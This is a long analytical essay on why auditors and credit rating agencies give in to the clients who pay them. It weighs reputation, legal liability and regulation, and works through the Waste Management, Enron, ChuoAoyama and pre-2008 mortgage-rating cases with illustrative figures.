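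Cole and Cooley (2014) are less pessimistic. In *Rating Agencies*, they conclude that reputation ensures sound ratings even when issuers pay, although ratings that issuers keep unpublished still distort what investors learn. Mathis and Bolton also predict honesty when an agency has enough to lose, so the disagreement is mostly about which conditions hold in practice. Mathis and colleagues point out that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over the eight years before they wrote, as their model predicts, but ratings shopping by issuers or honest optimism could produce the same trend.

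### Matching the remedy to the cause

Heavier penalties should reduce deliberate inflation by making exposure more damaging, but they don't stop clients from shopping among honest agencies. Moore and colleagues doubt that penalties do much about unconscious bias either, because auditors can't correct a bias they don't know they have, and because a penalty is distant and unlikely while the client's displeasure is immediate. Disclosing the conflict of interest has a similar weakness. Bazerman and Loewenstein told the SEC that the public, like the auditors, underestimates the bias.

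Bolton and colleagues favor making issuers pay for a rating in advance, whatever it turns out to be. In their model this ends deliberate inflation, since the agency no longer earns more by proposing a good rating. In practice an agency might still want to please an issuer that could hire it again. Because issuers could still keep unwelcome ratings private, Bolton and colleagues would also require agencies to publish every rating an issuer has paid for. This would stop issuers from openly shopping for ratings, but an issuer could still sound out several agencies informally and commission only the one that seemed most generous. And if the laboratory results carry over to real agencies, analysts on a flat fee would still lean toward the issuer.

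More competition may not solve the problem. In the same model, two honest agencies serve the market better than one that inflates its ratings, but worse than one honest agency, because the issuer has more chances to shop. The evidence is mixed. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) cites research finding that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings as competition from Fitch increased. It also cites a study of insurance ratings in which S&P entered a market that one firm had controlled and applied stricter standards than that firm.

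Unconscious bias calls for a more drastic change. Bazerman and Loewenstein urged the SEC to eliminate the conflict of interest created by the client's power to hire and fire its auditor, rather than turn to better training or stronger sanctions. For ratings, Mathis and colleagues propose a "platform-pays" model, in which the issuer pays a central platform and the platform chooses the agency, so the issuer cannot shop for an agency or reward one with repeat business. The issuer could still seek extra ratings elsewhere, as Jeon and Lovo note of a similar plan. An auditor chosen by an outsider would still spend months working alongside the client's managers.

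Separating the fee from the verdict also has a drawback. Careful analysis is expensive, and an agency that has already received its fee may gain little by doing it. Bolton and colleagues show that such an agency could do the minimum, and that issuers who expected this would not hire it. They therefore want a regulator to check the agencies' methods as well.

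## The view that refusal depends on law and oversight

Other scholars, most of them lawyers, argue that neither reputation nor the client's money settles the matter, because courts and regulators can change what giving in costs. The rule used so far compares G, the profit from pleasing the client, with p × L, the chance of exposure times the profit that exposure would destroy. Suppose an exposed firm also has a chance w of having to pay damages or fines of D. It should then refuse when

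G < p × (L + w × D)

Legal liability matters most when reputation is a weak deterrent. The hypothetical audit firm with a $50 million client and $136 million of other profit at stake would give in to the client unless the chance of exposure was above 37%. If an exposed firm also had to pay $1 billion in damages, the threshold would fall to 4.4%.

### Kraakman's conditions

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people who could have prevented misconduct but did not plan it and were not its main beneficiaries. He called such penalties "gatekeeper liability".

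Kraakman set four conditions for such liability to work. First, penalties on the wrongdoers themselves must be inadequate. For example, fining a company close to bankruptcy does little to deter managers who publish false figures to save their jobs. Second, the gatekeeper must lack a sufficient reason of its own to refuse, because if it had one, the law would only add cost. Third, its refusal must stop the misconduct even if the wrongdoer wants to go ahead and could hire someone else. Fourth, the law must be able to make the gatekeeper look for misconduct at a reasonable cost.

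A listed company can't easily get around an auditor's refusal, because it must file audited accounts and disclose any change of auditor, whereas an issuer who dislikes one agency's credit rating can often use another's. But auditors can struggle to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), describes Aurora Foods, whose managers allegedly disabled accounting software and created a second set of books to fool their auditors. An audit thorough enough to catch this would have been very expensive, and Partnoy sees little benefit to society in making auditors pay for missing it.

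### Coffee's account of the 1990s

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, used similar reasoning to explain the American accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. In *Understanding Enron* (2002), he argued that during the 1990s gatekeepers came to risk less and gain more by going along with managers' misbehavior. He was not surprised that more companies then had to correct their past accounts.

In an interview with Multinational Monitor (2002), Coffee named two legal changes. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the US Supreme Court ruled that investors could not sue a firm for aiding and abetting someone else's securities fraud. They could still sue an auditor over false statements in its own opinion. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made those suits harder to bring by requiring investors to set out facts that strongly suggested intent or recklessness, usually before they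 could obtain the auditor's files.

The Act also limited many auditors' liability. Before the Act, if a bankrupt client's fraud had cost investors $500 million, an auditor who was partly to blame could have had to pay all of it. Under the Act, an auditor who did not know about the fraud and bore 10% of the responsibility would generally owe $50 million, or up to $75 million if the client could not pay.

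Coffee said that a client had once provided less than one percent of an audit firm's revenue, but that consulting had meanwhile turned some clients into much larger sources of income. In *Gatekeepers* (2006), he adds that companies had begun paying executives more in shares and options, which gave executives a stronger reason to want flattering accounts.

*Gatekeeper Failures* (Fox 2008), a review of the book, repeats its story about Arthur Andersen's audit of the telephone company WorldCom. WorldCom's managers were exaggerating income by recording ordinary expenses as investments. Andersen's staff had guessed that managers would be most likely to use this method, but they did not test for it because they wanted to please the managers and win more consulting work.

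Invented figures show how the two changes compound. Suppose a firm that is exposed loses $136 million in business and has a 50% chance of paying $1 billion. New laws then halve the chance of payment and reduce the amount to $300 million, while consulting raises the client's value from $50 million to $100 million. The table gives the chance of exposure above which the firm should refuse.

| | Audit only ($50m) | Audit and consulting ($100m) |
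|---|---|---|
| Old liability rules | 7.9% | 15.7% |
| New liability rules | 23.7% | 47.4% |

Fox considers it beyond dispute that liability fell, and thinks that the combination of lower liability and greater temptation probably explains much of what went wrong. But the new rules applied to every audit firm, and a disproportionate share of the failures occurred at Andersen. Fox suggests that a badly run firm can last for some time before its failures come to light and its clients leave.

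Coffee also blamed conflicts of interest inside the firms, the declining value of reputation, and weak competition. He argued that when only a few firms are left and all have had scandals, no firm's reputation suffers much by comparison. Fox finds this unconvincing because if fewer firms share the market, each has a longer record, which makes it easier to tell low standards from bad luck.

A comparison with Britain also suggests that liability is only part of the explanation. Coffee (2019) writes in *Why Do Auditors Fail?* that penalties in the US are often about ten times those in the UK, yet scandals seemed evenly distributed between the two countries. In one US case, a court in 2018 ordered the audit firm PwC to pay $625.3 million for failing to detect a $2.3 billion fraud at Colonial Bank, though PwC later settled for $335 million. The comparison is rough, because lawsuits bring scandals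 to light, and a country with more lawsuits may simply discover more fraud.

Coffee thinks the deeper problem is that managers may prefer an undemanding audit, which leads auditors to compete by cutting costs. For countries that discourage large investor lawsuits, he proposes giving investors more say in choosing the auditor. The regulator would grade auditors on a fixed curve and publish the grades, and holders of perhaps 10% of a company's shares could nominate a replacement auditor for shareholders to vote on.

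### Ratings as protected opinions

Rating agencies had even less to fear from lawsuits. US courts long treated ratings as opinions on matters of public concern, which the First Amendment protects much as it protects newspaper editorials. The agencies began as publishers and made their ratings public. A rating is also a judgment about the future, which is hard to prove false even if the borrower later defaults.

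In 1993 a Colorado school district hired two agencies, but not Moody's, to rate its bonds. During the sale, Moody's published a comment that the outlook for the district's debt was negative, and the district had to offer investors better terms. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the district could not recover its losses, because the comment was too vague to be proved false. Free speech protected the agency's independence here, since issuers who could sue over every unfavorable opinion would have another way to pressure agencies for favorable ones.

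The defense also protected agencies accused of rating too generously. Orange County, California, sued S&P for about $2 billion after going bankrupt in 1994. The judge required the county to prove that S&P had known its ratings were false or had recklessly disregarded the truth, as a public official must do when suing a newspaper. The county settled for $140,000.

The comparison with journalism is weak when the issuer pays, because newspapers do not normally charge the companies they write about. In 2003 a federal appeals court refused to let Fitch claim a journalist's protection for withholding documents, partly because Fitch had helped a client decide how to structure the deal it was rating. In 2009 a New York judge denied First Amendment protection to ratings that an agency had given only to a small group of investors.

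### The regulatory licence

Law can also make gatekeepers less careful. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, Partnoy (1999) tried to explain why the rating agencies had prospered since the mid-1970s even though, in his view, their ratings had become less informative. In October 1998, for instance, the quality of most bonds fell sharply while most ratings stayed the same.

Partnoy argued that once regulators write ratings into their rules, an agency sells a regulatory licence as well as information, and issuers will pay for the licence even if investors learn nothing from the rating. If regulators also restrict who can give these ratings, the agencies can charge more without attracting new rivals. White told the Senate that at the end of 2000 there were only three nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs), the agencies whose ratings regulators accepted.

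As evidence, Partnoy pointed to products that helped investors get around the rules. Some funds barred from buying risky bonds could buy a highly rated option or note that exposed them to the same risk. He also quoted Thomas McGuire, a senior Moody's executive, who in 1995 called regulators' use of ratings the cause of a "chronic sickness" in the business.

Partnoy wanted regulators to replace ratings with credit spreads, the extra interest investors demand for holding a bond instead of a safe government bond. If a government bond pays 5% and a company's bond pays 6.5%, the spread is 1.5 percentage points. The spread should reflect any published rating along with whatever else investors know. But spreads also widen in a panic, so a rule based on them could force funds to sell at the worst time.

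A defender of the agencies can answer that higher-rated bonds do default less often. Partnoy replied that agencies often downgrade a borrower only after the bad news is public, and that a downgrade can itself cause trouble. Chrysler's interest costs rose by $38 million a year when Moody's and S&P downgraded $1.1 billion of its debt in 1991. A stronger objection is that many funds write ratings into their own investment rules, which suggests that some demand does not come from regulation. White also favors ending regulators' reliance on ratings. Congress responded to the agencies' failures with reforms in 2010, but Partnoy argues that regulators have thwarted them (*What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, 2017).

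### A certificate that nobody reads

Partnoy illustrated the argument with an invented company that certifies meat. At first, shoppers decide for themselves whether to trust its certificates, so the company cannot risk approving meat padded with fat and filler. Then the government allows people to buy only meat that an approved company has certified. Shoppers may then stop reading the certificates, since all the meat on sale has one.

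In this example, the company expects $100 million in future profit, and a seller offers it $1 million to approve padded meat, with a 5% chance of exposure. Before the rule, exposure would drive away the company's customers, so its expected loss is $5 million and refusing is more profitable. After the rule, sellers need certificates whatever shoppers think of the company, so it loses its business only if the government withdraws its approval of the company. If the government does this after one in ten exposures, the expected loss is $500,000 and approving the meat is more profitable.

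Coffee's argument suggests that liability could restore the reason to refuse. If an exposed company also had to pay shoppers $20 million, its expected loss would rise to $1.5 million. But shoppers might struggle to win in court, because people who sue for fraud normally have to show that they relied on the false statement, and nobody read this one. In securities cases, US courts often presume that investors relied on a market price that the false statement distorted, but a certificate that everyone ignores would not affect the price. Liability would work better if legislators removed the reliance requirement or if a regulator brought the case.

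Partnoy would abolish the rule, which would force the company to win back shoppers' trust or close. Shoppers would lose nothing if the certificates were worthless, but they would be harmed if the certificates had kept some bad meat out of the shops, because they have no equivalent of credit spreads for judging which meat is safe. A government that keeps the rule needs to inspect the certifier's work itself, since shoppers no longer have much reason to check.

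### Defensive gatekeepers

Some scholars doubt that the law should rely heavily on liability. Stephen Choi argues in *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* that contracts alone should often give certifiers enough reason to screen carefully. Tuch (2017) notes in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. Partnoy observes that law firms spend huge amounts of time investigating securities deals but give extraordinarily narrow opinions. Cunningham argues that the threat of liability makes gatekeepers less willing to look for fraud, and proposes rewarding those who do it well.

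Liability can also be costly for gatekeepers who have done nothing wrong. Coffee reports that PwC paid $50 million toward a settlement over the Brazilian oil company Petrobras to avoid an appeal, even though a judge had already dismissed the claims against it. *Securitizing Audit Failure Risk* (2007) describes the common argument that auditors' damages should be capped because insurance against the largest claims is scarce or unavailable. If a judgment destroyed one of the Big Four, large companies would have even fewer auditors to choose from. Courts and prosecutors may hesitate to let that happen, which makes the threat of liability less credible.

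Liability may even discourage a firm from checking its own partners' work. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) discusses research by Jennifer Arlen showing that a firm may investigate its employees less if it is liable for whatever wrongdoing comes to light. An audit firm that concludes a partner approved bad accounts has in effect admitted that the firm itself approved them.

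Supporters of liability reply that better rules can reduce these problems. Partnoy proposed in 2001 that a gatekeeper should pay an agreed percentage of whatever the issuer pays defrauded investors, however careful the gatekeeper had been. The gatekeeper would disclose the percentage in advance, and the law would set a minimum, perhaps between 1% and 5%. At 10%, an issuer's $300 million settlement would cost the gatekeeper $30 million. Gatekeepers would gain nothing from paperwork produced only to prove their diligence, and courts would not have to decide how careful they had been. But an auditor that insisted on correcting an old error might set off a lawsuit that it would have to help pay for. Kraakman describes a mixed system that could reduce this problem, in which a firm always bears some liability for its employees' misconduct but owes more if it failed to monitor them properly.

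Fox also opposes simply reversing the legal changes of the 1990s. Litigation is expensive, and clever managers can mislead investors while following the accounting rules. He would require an investment bank to certify each listed company's regular filings and to accept limited liability if it failed to investigate them properly. Banks have more capital than law firms and already do similar checks when they take companies public. But the company would still pay the bank, so the liability would have to be large enough to outweigh the bank's interest in keeping the client.

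## Enron: did a valuable reputation hold Arthur Andersen back?

If reputation keeps auditors honest, it should have kept Arthur Andersen honest. The firm was one of the five largest auditors in the world, with revenue of about $9.3 billion in its 2001 financial year. Enron, the Houston energy company whose audit led to Andersen's ruin, paid it about $52 million in 2000, or 0.6% of that sum. Andersen still gave Enron clean opinions for years while its partners worried about the accounts. It had done much the same in the 1990s with the garbage company Waste Management, and that case left a fuller record of how the firm gave in to its client.

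### Waste Management

Andersen had audited Waste Management since before the company went public in 1971 and regarded it as a "crown jewel" client. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001), a settlement order whose findings Andersen neither admitted nor denied, every chief financial officer of the public company until 1997 had been an Andersen auditor. In the early 1990s Waste Management froze the fee for its corporate audit but let Andersen earn more from "special work". From 1991 to 1997 Andersen billed the company's headquarters about $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other services, and a related firm, Andersen Consulting, billed about $6 million more. Robert Allgyer, the partner who led the audit, was also marketing director of Andersen's Chicago office, and Andersen considered its billings to Waste Management when it set his pay.

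Waste Management inflated its profits mainly by postponing expenses. For example, if a company assumes that its garbage trucks will sell for more at the end of their lives, it can deduct less from this year's profit. Andersen's staff noticed aggressive accounting as early as 1988. In the 1993 audit they identified $128 million of misstatements. Correcting these would have cut net income before special items by 12%. The staff drafted the corrections, but the company refused to record them.

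Andersen's rules required Allgyer to consult senior colleagues when proposed corrections exceeded 8% of net income. He consulted two senior partners and then the firm's managing partner, who all agreed to a clean opinion. They reasoned that most of the misstatements came from earlier years, so the effect on 1993 alone was not material. Allgyer negotiated with the company only after they had agreed, which left him little to bargain with. The company's finance chiefs signed a list of "Action Steps" that typically gave it five to seven years to write off the accumulated errors. Allgyer told the audit committee how large the errors were and that there was a plan, but he did not give the committee the document.

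The company largely failed to carry out the plan, and Andersen gave it a clean opinion every year.

| Audit year | Corrections Andersen proposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $128 million | The company refused them and signed the Action Steps |
| 1994 | $163 million | Andersen complained to the audit committee that managers had not followed the plan |
| 1995 | $67 million | The company had already set $160 million of expenses and old errors against an unrelated gain |
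| 1996 | $105 million | Andersen stopped monitoring the plan |

In 1995 Allgyer and a colleague recognized that using the gain this way without telling investors broke the accounting rules. They asked another senior partner, Robert Kutsenda, whether Andersen would have to qualify or withhold its opinion. Kutsenda decided it would not, because he thought the amount was immaterial, although it equaled 10% of pre-tax income. The maneuver also brought the remaining corrections below the 8% threshold, so Allgyer no longer had to consult as widely.

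New managers corrected the accounts in February 1998. The company admitted that it had overstated its pre-tax earnings by $1.43 billion, then the largest correction in the SEC's history. Andersen gave the corrected accounts a clean opinion too, and so conceded that its earlier opinions had been wrong.

Differences between a partner's interests and the firm's cannot fully explain this, because the managing partner of the whole firm agreed to the opinions. The senior partners may have believed the errors were immaterial. But in a February 1994 memo, Andersen described the Action Steps as bringing the company to "a minimum acceptable level of accounting", which implies that the accounts it was about to approve fell below that level.

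The SEC also explained why giving way once makes it harder to refuse later. An auditor that forces a correction in the second year reveals that its first opinion was wrong, so refusing can also expose it. Suppose the invented firm, with a $50 million client and $2 billion at stake, faces a 10% chance of exposure if it approves false accounts. In the first year, the expected loss from approving them is $200 million, so the firm should refuse. If it approves them anyway, and refusing in the second year carries an 8% chance of exposing the first opinion, refusing then reduces the expected loss by only $40 million, which is less than the client is worth.

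Andersen's punishment was mild. In June 2001 it settled the SEC's fraud complaint over Waste Management for $7 million, and the SEC suspended four of its partners. By then the firm had promoted one of the four, Kutsenda, to manage its global risk (Brickey 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). Terry Hatchett, who ran Andersen in North America, stressed that the allegations concerned a single client and that some of the work was more than seven years old (CNNMoney 2001, *Andersen wrong on audits*). Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, cite a figure of $27 million for everything Andersen paid to settle claims over Waste Management. That is roughly what Waste Management's headquarters had paid Andersen and Andersen Consulting in fees over seven years.

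### One of Enron's partnerships

Enron kept losses and debts out of its accounts by dealing with partnerships that it treated as independent. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran two of them, LJM1 and LJM2, with the board's permission. At a hearing published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Collapse of Enron* (2005), Senator Byron Dorgan said Fastow had put $25,000 into one deal and taken out $4.5 million sixty days later.

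An arrangement called Raptor I, which the board authorized in May 2000, worked as follows.

1. Enron owned stakes in other companies and counted changes in their market value as profit or loss. A fall in their prices would therefore reduce its reported earnings.
2. Enron and LJM2 set up a new company, Talon, with LJM2 as the outside investor. Under the rules of the time, Enron could leave such a company out of its own accounts if an independent investor controlled it and had put up at least 3% of its assets.
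3. Enron supplied most of Talon's resources, in the form of its own stock.
4. Talon promised to pay Enron if the investments lost value. When they did, Enron recorded what Talon owed it as a gain, which canceled the loss.

Suppose the investments fall by $200 million while Talon holds Enron stock worth $300 million. Enron reports no loss, because Talon can cover it. But Talon can pay only with stock that came from Enron, so Enron's shareholders bear the loss anyway. If Enron's share price also halves, Talon's stock is worth only $150 million, which is too little to cover the loss.

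Baird and Picker (2002), in *Enron*, reprint part of an investigation that Enron's board commissioned from a committee under William Powers, a law school dean. When directors first considered the Raptor I deal, someone at the meeting, apparently the corporate secretary, noted that it "does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility", meaning swings in reported profit. Powers later objected that a hedge that transfers no risk is not a real hedge. The directors also saw a list of the deal's risks. The first was "accounting scrutiny", with the reassurance that Enron's chief accounting officer and Andersen had reviewed the transaction. The directors were relying on Andersen's name much as the reputation argument says investors do.

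Andersen had also helped structure many of the LJM deals, so it was judging arrangements it had been paid to work on. The Raptors eventually inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion. Andersen did not let Powers interview its staff, so his account lacks the firm's own explanation.

### What Andersen's partners thought of Enron

Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The lead partner, David Duncan, knew that the accounts were risky. The U.S. Senate (2002), investigating Enron's board, obtained the notes he used to brief the company's audit committee in February 1999. Under a list of accounting practices, Duncan had written "Obviously, we are on board with all of these", adding that many "push limits". Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001 and put Enron in its "Maximum" risk category in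 1999 and 2000. But at the 1999 meeting it did not urge Enron to change anything, and the committee's chair, Robert Jaedicke, recalled that the auditors usually expressed comfort with the transactions.

On February 5, 2001, fourteen senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email one partner wrote the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, the amounts Enron kept off its balance sheet, and its dependence on deals to meet its financial targets. They described some of its earnings as "intelligent gambling". They also discussed the possibility of fees from Enron reaching $100 million a year. They decided to keep Enron because Andersen appeared to have "the appropriate people and processes in place" to serve it and manage the risk.

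The partners' meeting resembles the weighing of client against reputation that Easterbrook's argument assumes, but they favored the client. Perhaps they were betting that no one would find out. They may also have read ambiguous evidence generously because they wanted to keep the client, as Bazerman and Loewenstein would predict. The most innocent explanation is that a partner could have thought Enron's accounting aggressive but permissible, since Enron was inventing transactions that, according to the email, no specific rules covered. This explanation is harder to accept because Andersen did not listen to its own specialist.

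Carl Bass worked in the Professional Standards Group, which advised Andersen's audit teams on difficult accounting questions. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* that he sent a series of emails objecting to Enron's off-books partnerships, including the Raptors. According to Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*, Bass also questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to report in 2000 on a deal with the video rental chain Blockbuster. An Andersen executive wrote in a note, "Client sees need to replace Carl". Andersen took Bass off Enron work in 2001, after Enron's executives complained about him.

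A defender of the reputation view would want difficult questions to go to someone like Bass, who was not responsible for keeping the client. Andersen had such a person but let Enron influence who held the role. CFO magazine reported that Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, dismissed the suggestion that fees of $100 million a year had made the firm less vigilant when he appeared on television in January 2002. Bass's removal is stronger evidence against that denial than the fees are, because Enron's managers got their way on a decision that Andersen should have made alone.

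### The shredding and the collapse

On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. The SEC opened an inquiry the next day. According to Brickey, Andersen's Enron team began wholesale shredding on October 23, four days after Enron told the team about the inquiry. The order to stop came on November 9, the day after Andersen received an SEC subpoena. Andersen reported the shredding to the government on January 4, 2002, and announced it publicly on January 10.

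The Justice Department charged the firm itself with one count of obstructing justice and unsealed the indictment on March 14. A jury convicted Andersen in June after a six-week trial. A felony conviction disqualifies a firm from auditing public companies unless the SEC grants a waiver, and Andersen closed its public audit practice at the end of August. Its American workforce had shrunk from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000.

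Andersen's lawyers argued that the indictment alone would put the firm out of business and punish thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron or destroyed a document. Andersen had itself reported the shredding. The charge concerned only the destruction of documents, so the trial did not settle whether Andersen had knowingly approved false accounts.

In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. The law made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade someone to destroy documents in order to keep them out of an official proceeding. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove the firm knew it was doing wrong and had a particular proceeding in mind. The Court observed that companies commonly have policies for destroying old papers, and that such policies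 are not wrong in themselves. The ruling did not find Andersen innocent, but the Justice Department chose not to retry a firm that had almost ceased to exist.

Brickey, writing before the Supreme Court reversed the conviction, thought the prosecution was justified. Andersen had recently settled claims over both Waste Management and the appliance maker Sunbeam, yet it had promoted Kutsenda, who had also devised the document policy at the center of the shredding case. It refused to admit guilt as a firm. In her view, the threat of prosecution was one of the few incentives left that might have changed it. She also dismissed Andersen's legal arguments as contrived, which is hard to defend in full after the Court's decision. Her argument from Andersen's record is stronger, but it mainly supports punishing the firm for its audits, and the charge concerned the shredding.

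### Andersen's other clients

If investors valued Andersen's name, damage to it should have lowered the share prices of its other clients. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, tested this by comparing the returns on those shares around bad news about Andersen with their expected returns. In the three days after the firm admitted shredding documents, these shares did significantly worse than expected, and those of the Houston office's clients did worst. The size of a client's non-audit fees might also have mattered if investors were worried about Andersen's independence, but Chaney and Philipich could not show that it did.

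Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, calculated that these results implied 284 clients lost more than $10 billion in total. But they attributed the fall to other news, chiefly a sharp drop in the oil price over the same few days. Suppose energy companies make up 30% of one audit firm's clients and 10% of its rivals' clients, and cheaper oil cuts energy shares by 5%. The first firm's clients then lose 1.5% on average and the rivals' clients 0.5%, even though no investor has changed their mind about any auditor. Nelson and colleagues found that the oil price and the mix of industries accounted for the worse returns of Andersen's clients, including those of its Houston office. They also found little evidence of a reputation effect around two other events in the Enron scandal.

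The objection is most persuasive for Houston, where many companies depend on oil. It may not explain everything, since Skinner and Srinivasan cite research by Cahan and colleagues that found similar falls among Andersen's clients outside the United States. But even if the whole $10 billion reflected distrust of Andersen, its clients' shareholders bore that loss, and Andersen would suffer only if the clients left.

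Barton found that 95% of the switches away from Andersen came after the indictment. Clients waited partly because most American companies needed Andersen to finish their 2001 audits by the end of March and could hardly change auditors in January. After the indictment, even a client that trusted Andersen's work had good reason to leave, since the firm might not survive to complete the next audit. The departures are therefore weak evidence of how much damage the scandal alone would have done.

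### ChuoAoyama

A Japanese scandal provides a cleaner test. ChuoAoyama, PwC's Japanese affiliate, was one of the country's largest audit firms. Its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years, and the ChuoAoyama auditors on trial pleaded guilty to their part in the fraud. In May 2006 Japan's financial regulator ordered the firm to suspend its audits for two months from July.

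Skinner and Srinivasan chose this case because investors in Japan almost never sued auditors. In the United States, a client may leave a disgraced auditor because investors can no longer expect it to pay damages if an audit fails. That motive was largely absent in Japan, so concern about audit quality is a more likely reason for leaving.

ChuoAoyama had 469 listed clients in the financial year before the suspension. A year later, 362 of them were still with the firm or with a smaller, higher-quality affiliate that PwC had set up. ChuoAoyama and the affiliate had therefore lost 23% of these clients, while the other large firms usually lost around 1% of theirs a year. Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave, as the reputation argument predicts for clients who need investors' trust. They do not seem to have followed familiar partners, since the partners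 who had signed their accounts at ChuoAoyama did not sign at the new firm. They also did not appear to fear that ChuoAoyama would close. Departures stopped after July 2006 and resumed only after another client's accounting scandal, which led PwC to announce the firm's closure in February 2007.

The timing suggests that official action mattered more than the scandal. Kanebo revealed its fraud in 2004. Prosecutors searched ChuoAoyama's offices in July 2005 and later indicted three of its auditors. Yet the firm's client count barely changed, from 471 in the 2004 financial year to 469 in the 2005 financial year, which ended in March 2006. Some clients may already have decided to leave and been waiting for their annual meetings in June. But the suspension also forced clients to look for a temporary auditor, which was part of the work of switching.

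Evidence from other countries is mixed. A study by Lennox, cited by Skinner and Srinivasan, found that clients generally stayed with their auditor after audit failures in Britain from 1987 to 1994. Weber and colleagues found that unusually many clients in Germany dropped KPMG after an accounting scandal at the technology company ComROAD.

### How much Andersen stood to lose

Each threshold below is the chance of exposure above which Andersen should have refused Enron, according to the reputation formula. The thresholds assume that all of Andersen's revenue was equally profitable and would have lasted equally long.

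| Share of its other business Andersen would lose if exposed | Enron pays $52 million a year | Enron pays $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 23%, as at ChuoAoyama | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 11% | 22% |

Andersen in fact lost everything, but its partners had little reason to expect that in February 2001. Skinner and Srinivasan report that it had begun to lose clients in 2000, after its earlier scandals, but the firm was still growing. A partner who expected Enron to damage the firm no more than those scandals had might have put the loss nearer to 5%. Even then, a chance of exposure above 11% was plausible for a client in the firm's highest risk category. The partners probably also underestimated the chance that the accounts were wrong.

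At Waste Management and Enron, Andersen's senior partners discussed the danger and went ahead, so the firm's valuable reputation was not enough to make it refuse either client. Reputation may still have restrained Andersen elsewhere, since it had thousands of other clients and may have privately made some of them correct their figures.

Losing its reputation was a severe punishment for Andersen, but most clients stayed until the firm was indicted, and the harm fell largely on employees who had done nothing wrong. The collapse gave the surviving firms more reason to fear exposure. It also left only four large firms, which made prosecutors more cautious about destroying another. In 2005 the Justice Department had grounds to put KPMG on trial over fraudulent tax shelters, but instead let the firm pay $456 million and accept an outside monitor.

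## Mortgage securities before 2008: did rating agencies yield to their clients?

Andersen's partners gave way to particular clients, whereas the rating agencies misjudged a whole class of securities that many banks had paid them to rate. The agencies had good reason to please those banks. But they also relied on a view of house prices that many investors, bankers and regulators shared, so the faulty ratings alone do not show that the agencies yielded to their clients.

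### How a bank obtained a AAA rating

A bank selling mortgage securities could get a better rating by redesigning the security, whereas a company has to run its business better or borrow less. The bank could swap some of the loans or enlarge the lower tranches, which absorbed losses first, until the top tranche qualified for a AAA rating. Banks did the same with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which were built from tranches of other securities.

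*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how a CDO got its ratings. Ordinary mortgage securities got theirs in much the same way.

1. The bank's staff ran the planned pool through the agency's own software, which they could use for free. They often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating.
2. The bank sent an outline of the deal to one or more agencies. The pool was often incomplete, so analysts based their first assessment on what the bank expected to buy.
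3. The bank and the analysts discussed the assumptions. If the ratings still fell short, the bank could change the size of the tranches.
4. A committee at the agency approved the ratings, and the bank sold the tranches. The agency normally earned its full fee only if it issued the rating.

If the bank and the agency could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and use another agency. Investors did not see the rating the bank had turned down. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) add in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that the agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but a banker could tell one agency what another was offering.

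Suppose an agency charges $500,000 for a rating but only $50,000 if the bank takes the deal elsewhere. An analyst who insists on a larger cushion against losses risks $450,000 on this deal, as well as the bank's future business. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran part of Moody's CDO business, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker hired another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

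A few banks controlled most of the business. In a sample of 642 deals examined by the SEC's staff, 22 firms had arranged the subprime mortgage securities, CFO reported. Twelve of them accounted for 80% of those deals, or nearly 7% each on average. Enron, by comparison, provided 0.6% of Andersen's revenue. The agencies also rated companies and governments, so one bank's share of their total revenue was smaller than 7%, but losing one of the twelve would have seriously hurt a manager who ran only the mortgage business.

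### The boom and the downgrades

The three largest agencies doubled their combined revenue between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion (Levin 2010, *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*). Phil Angelides, who chaired the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, said at a hearing that Moody's revenue from rating complex products grew by 523% from 1998 to 2007 (HuffPost, *FCIC Testimony*). By his figures, Moody's rated 42,625 mortgage-backed securities AAA from 2000 through 2007, including 9,029 in 2006, or about 36 every working day that year.

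The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that more than 90% of the AAA ratings given in 2006 and 2007 to securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) were later cut to junk (below investment grade).

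Moody's and S&P cut the ratings of hundreds of subprime securities over a few days in July 2007. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) counted 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008. Nearly a third of them had originally been rated AAA.

A downgrade is a change in the agency's forecast, not a loss to the investor, and some downgraded tranches went on to pay in full. But investors had bought AAA tranches partly because the rating was supposed to be stable, and some had to sell under their own rules when the rating fell.

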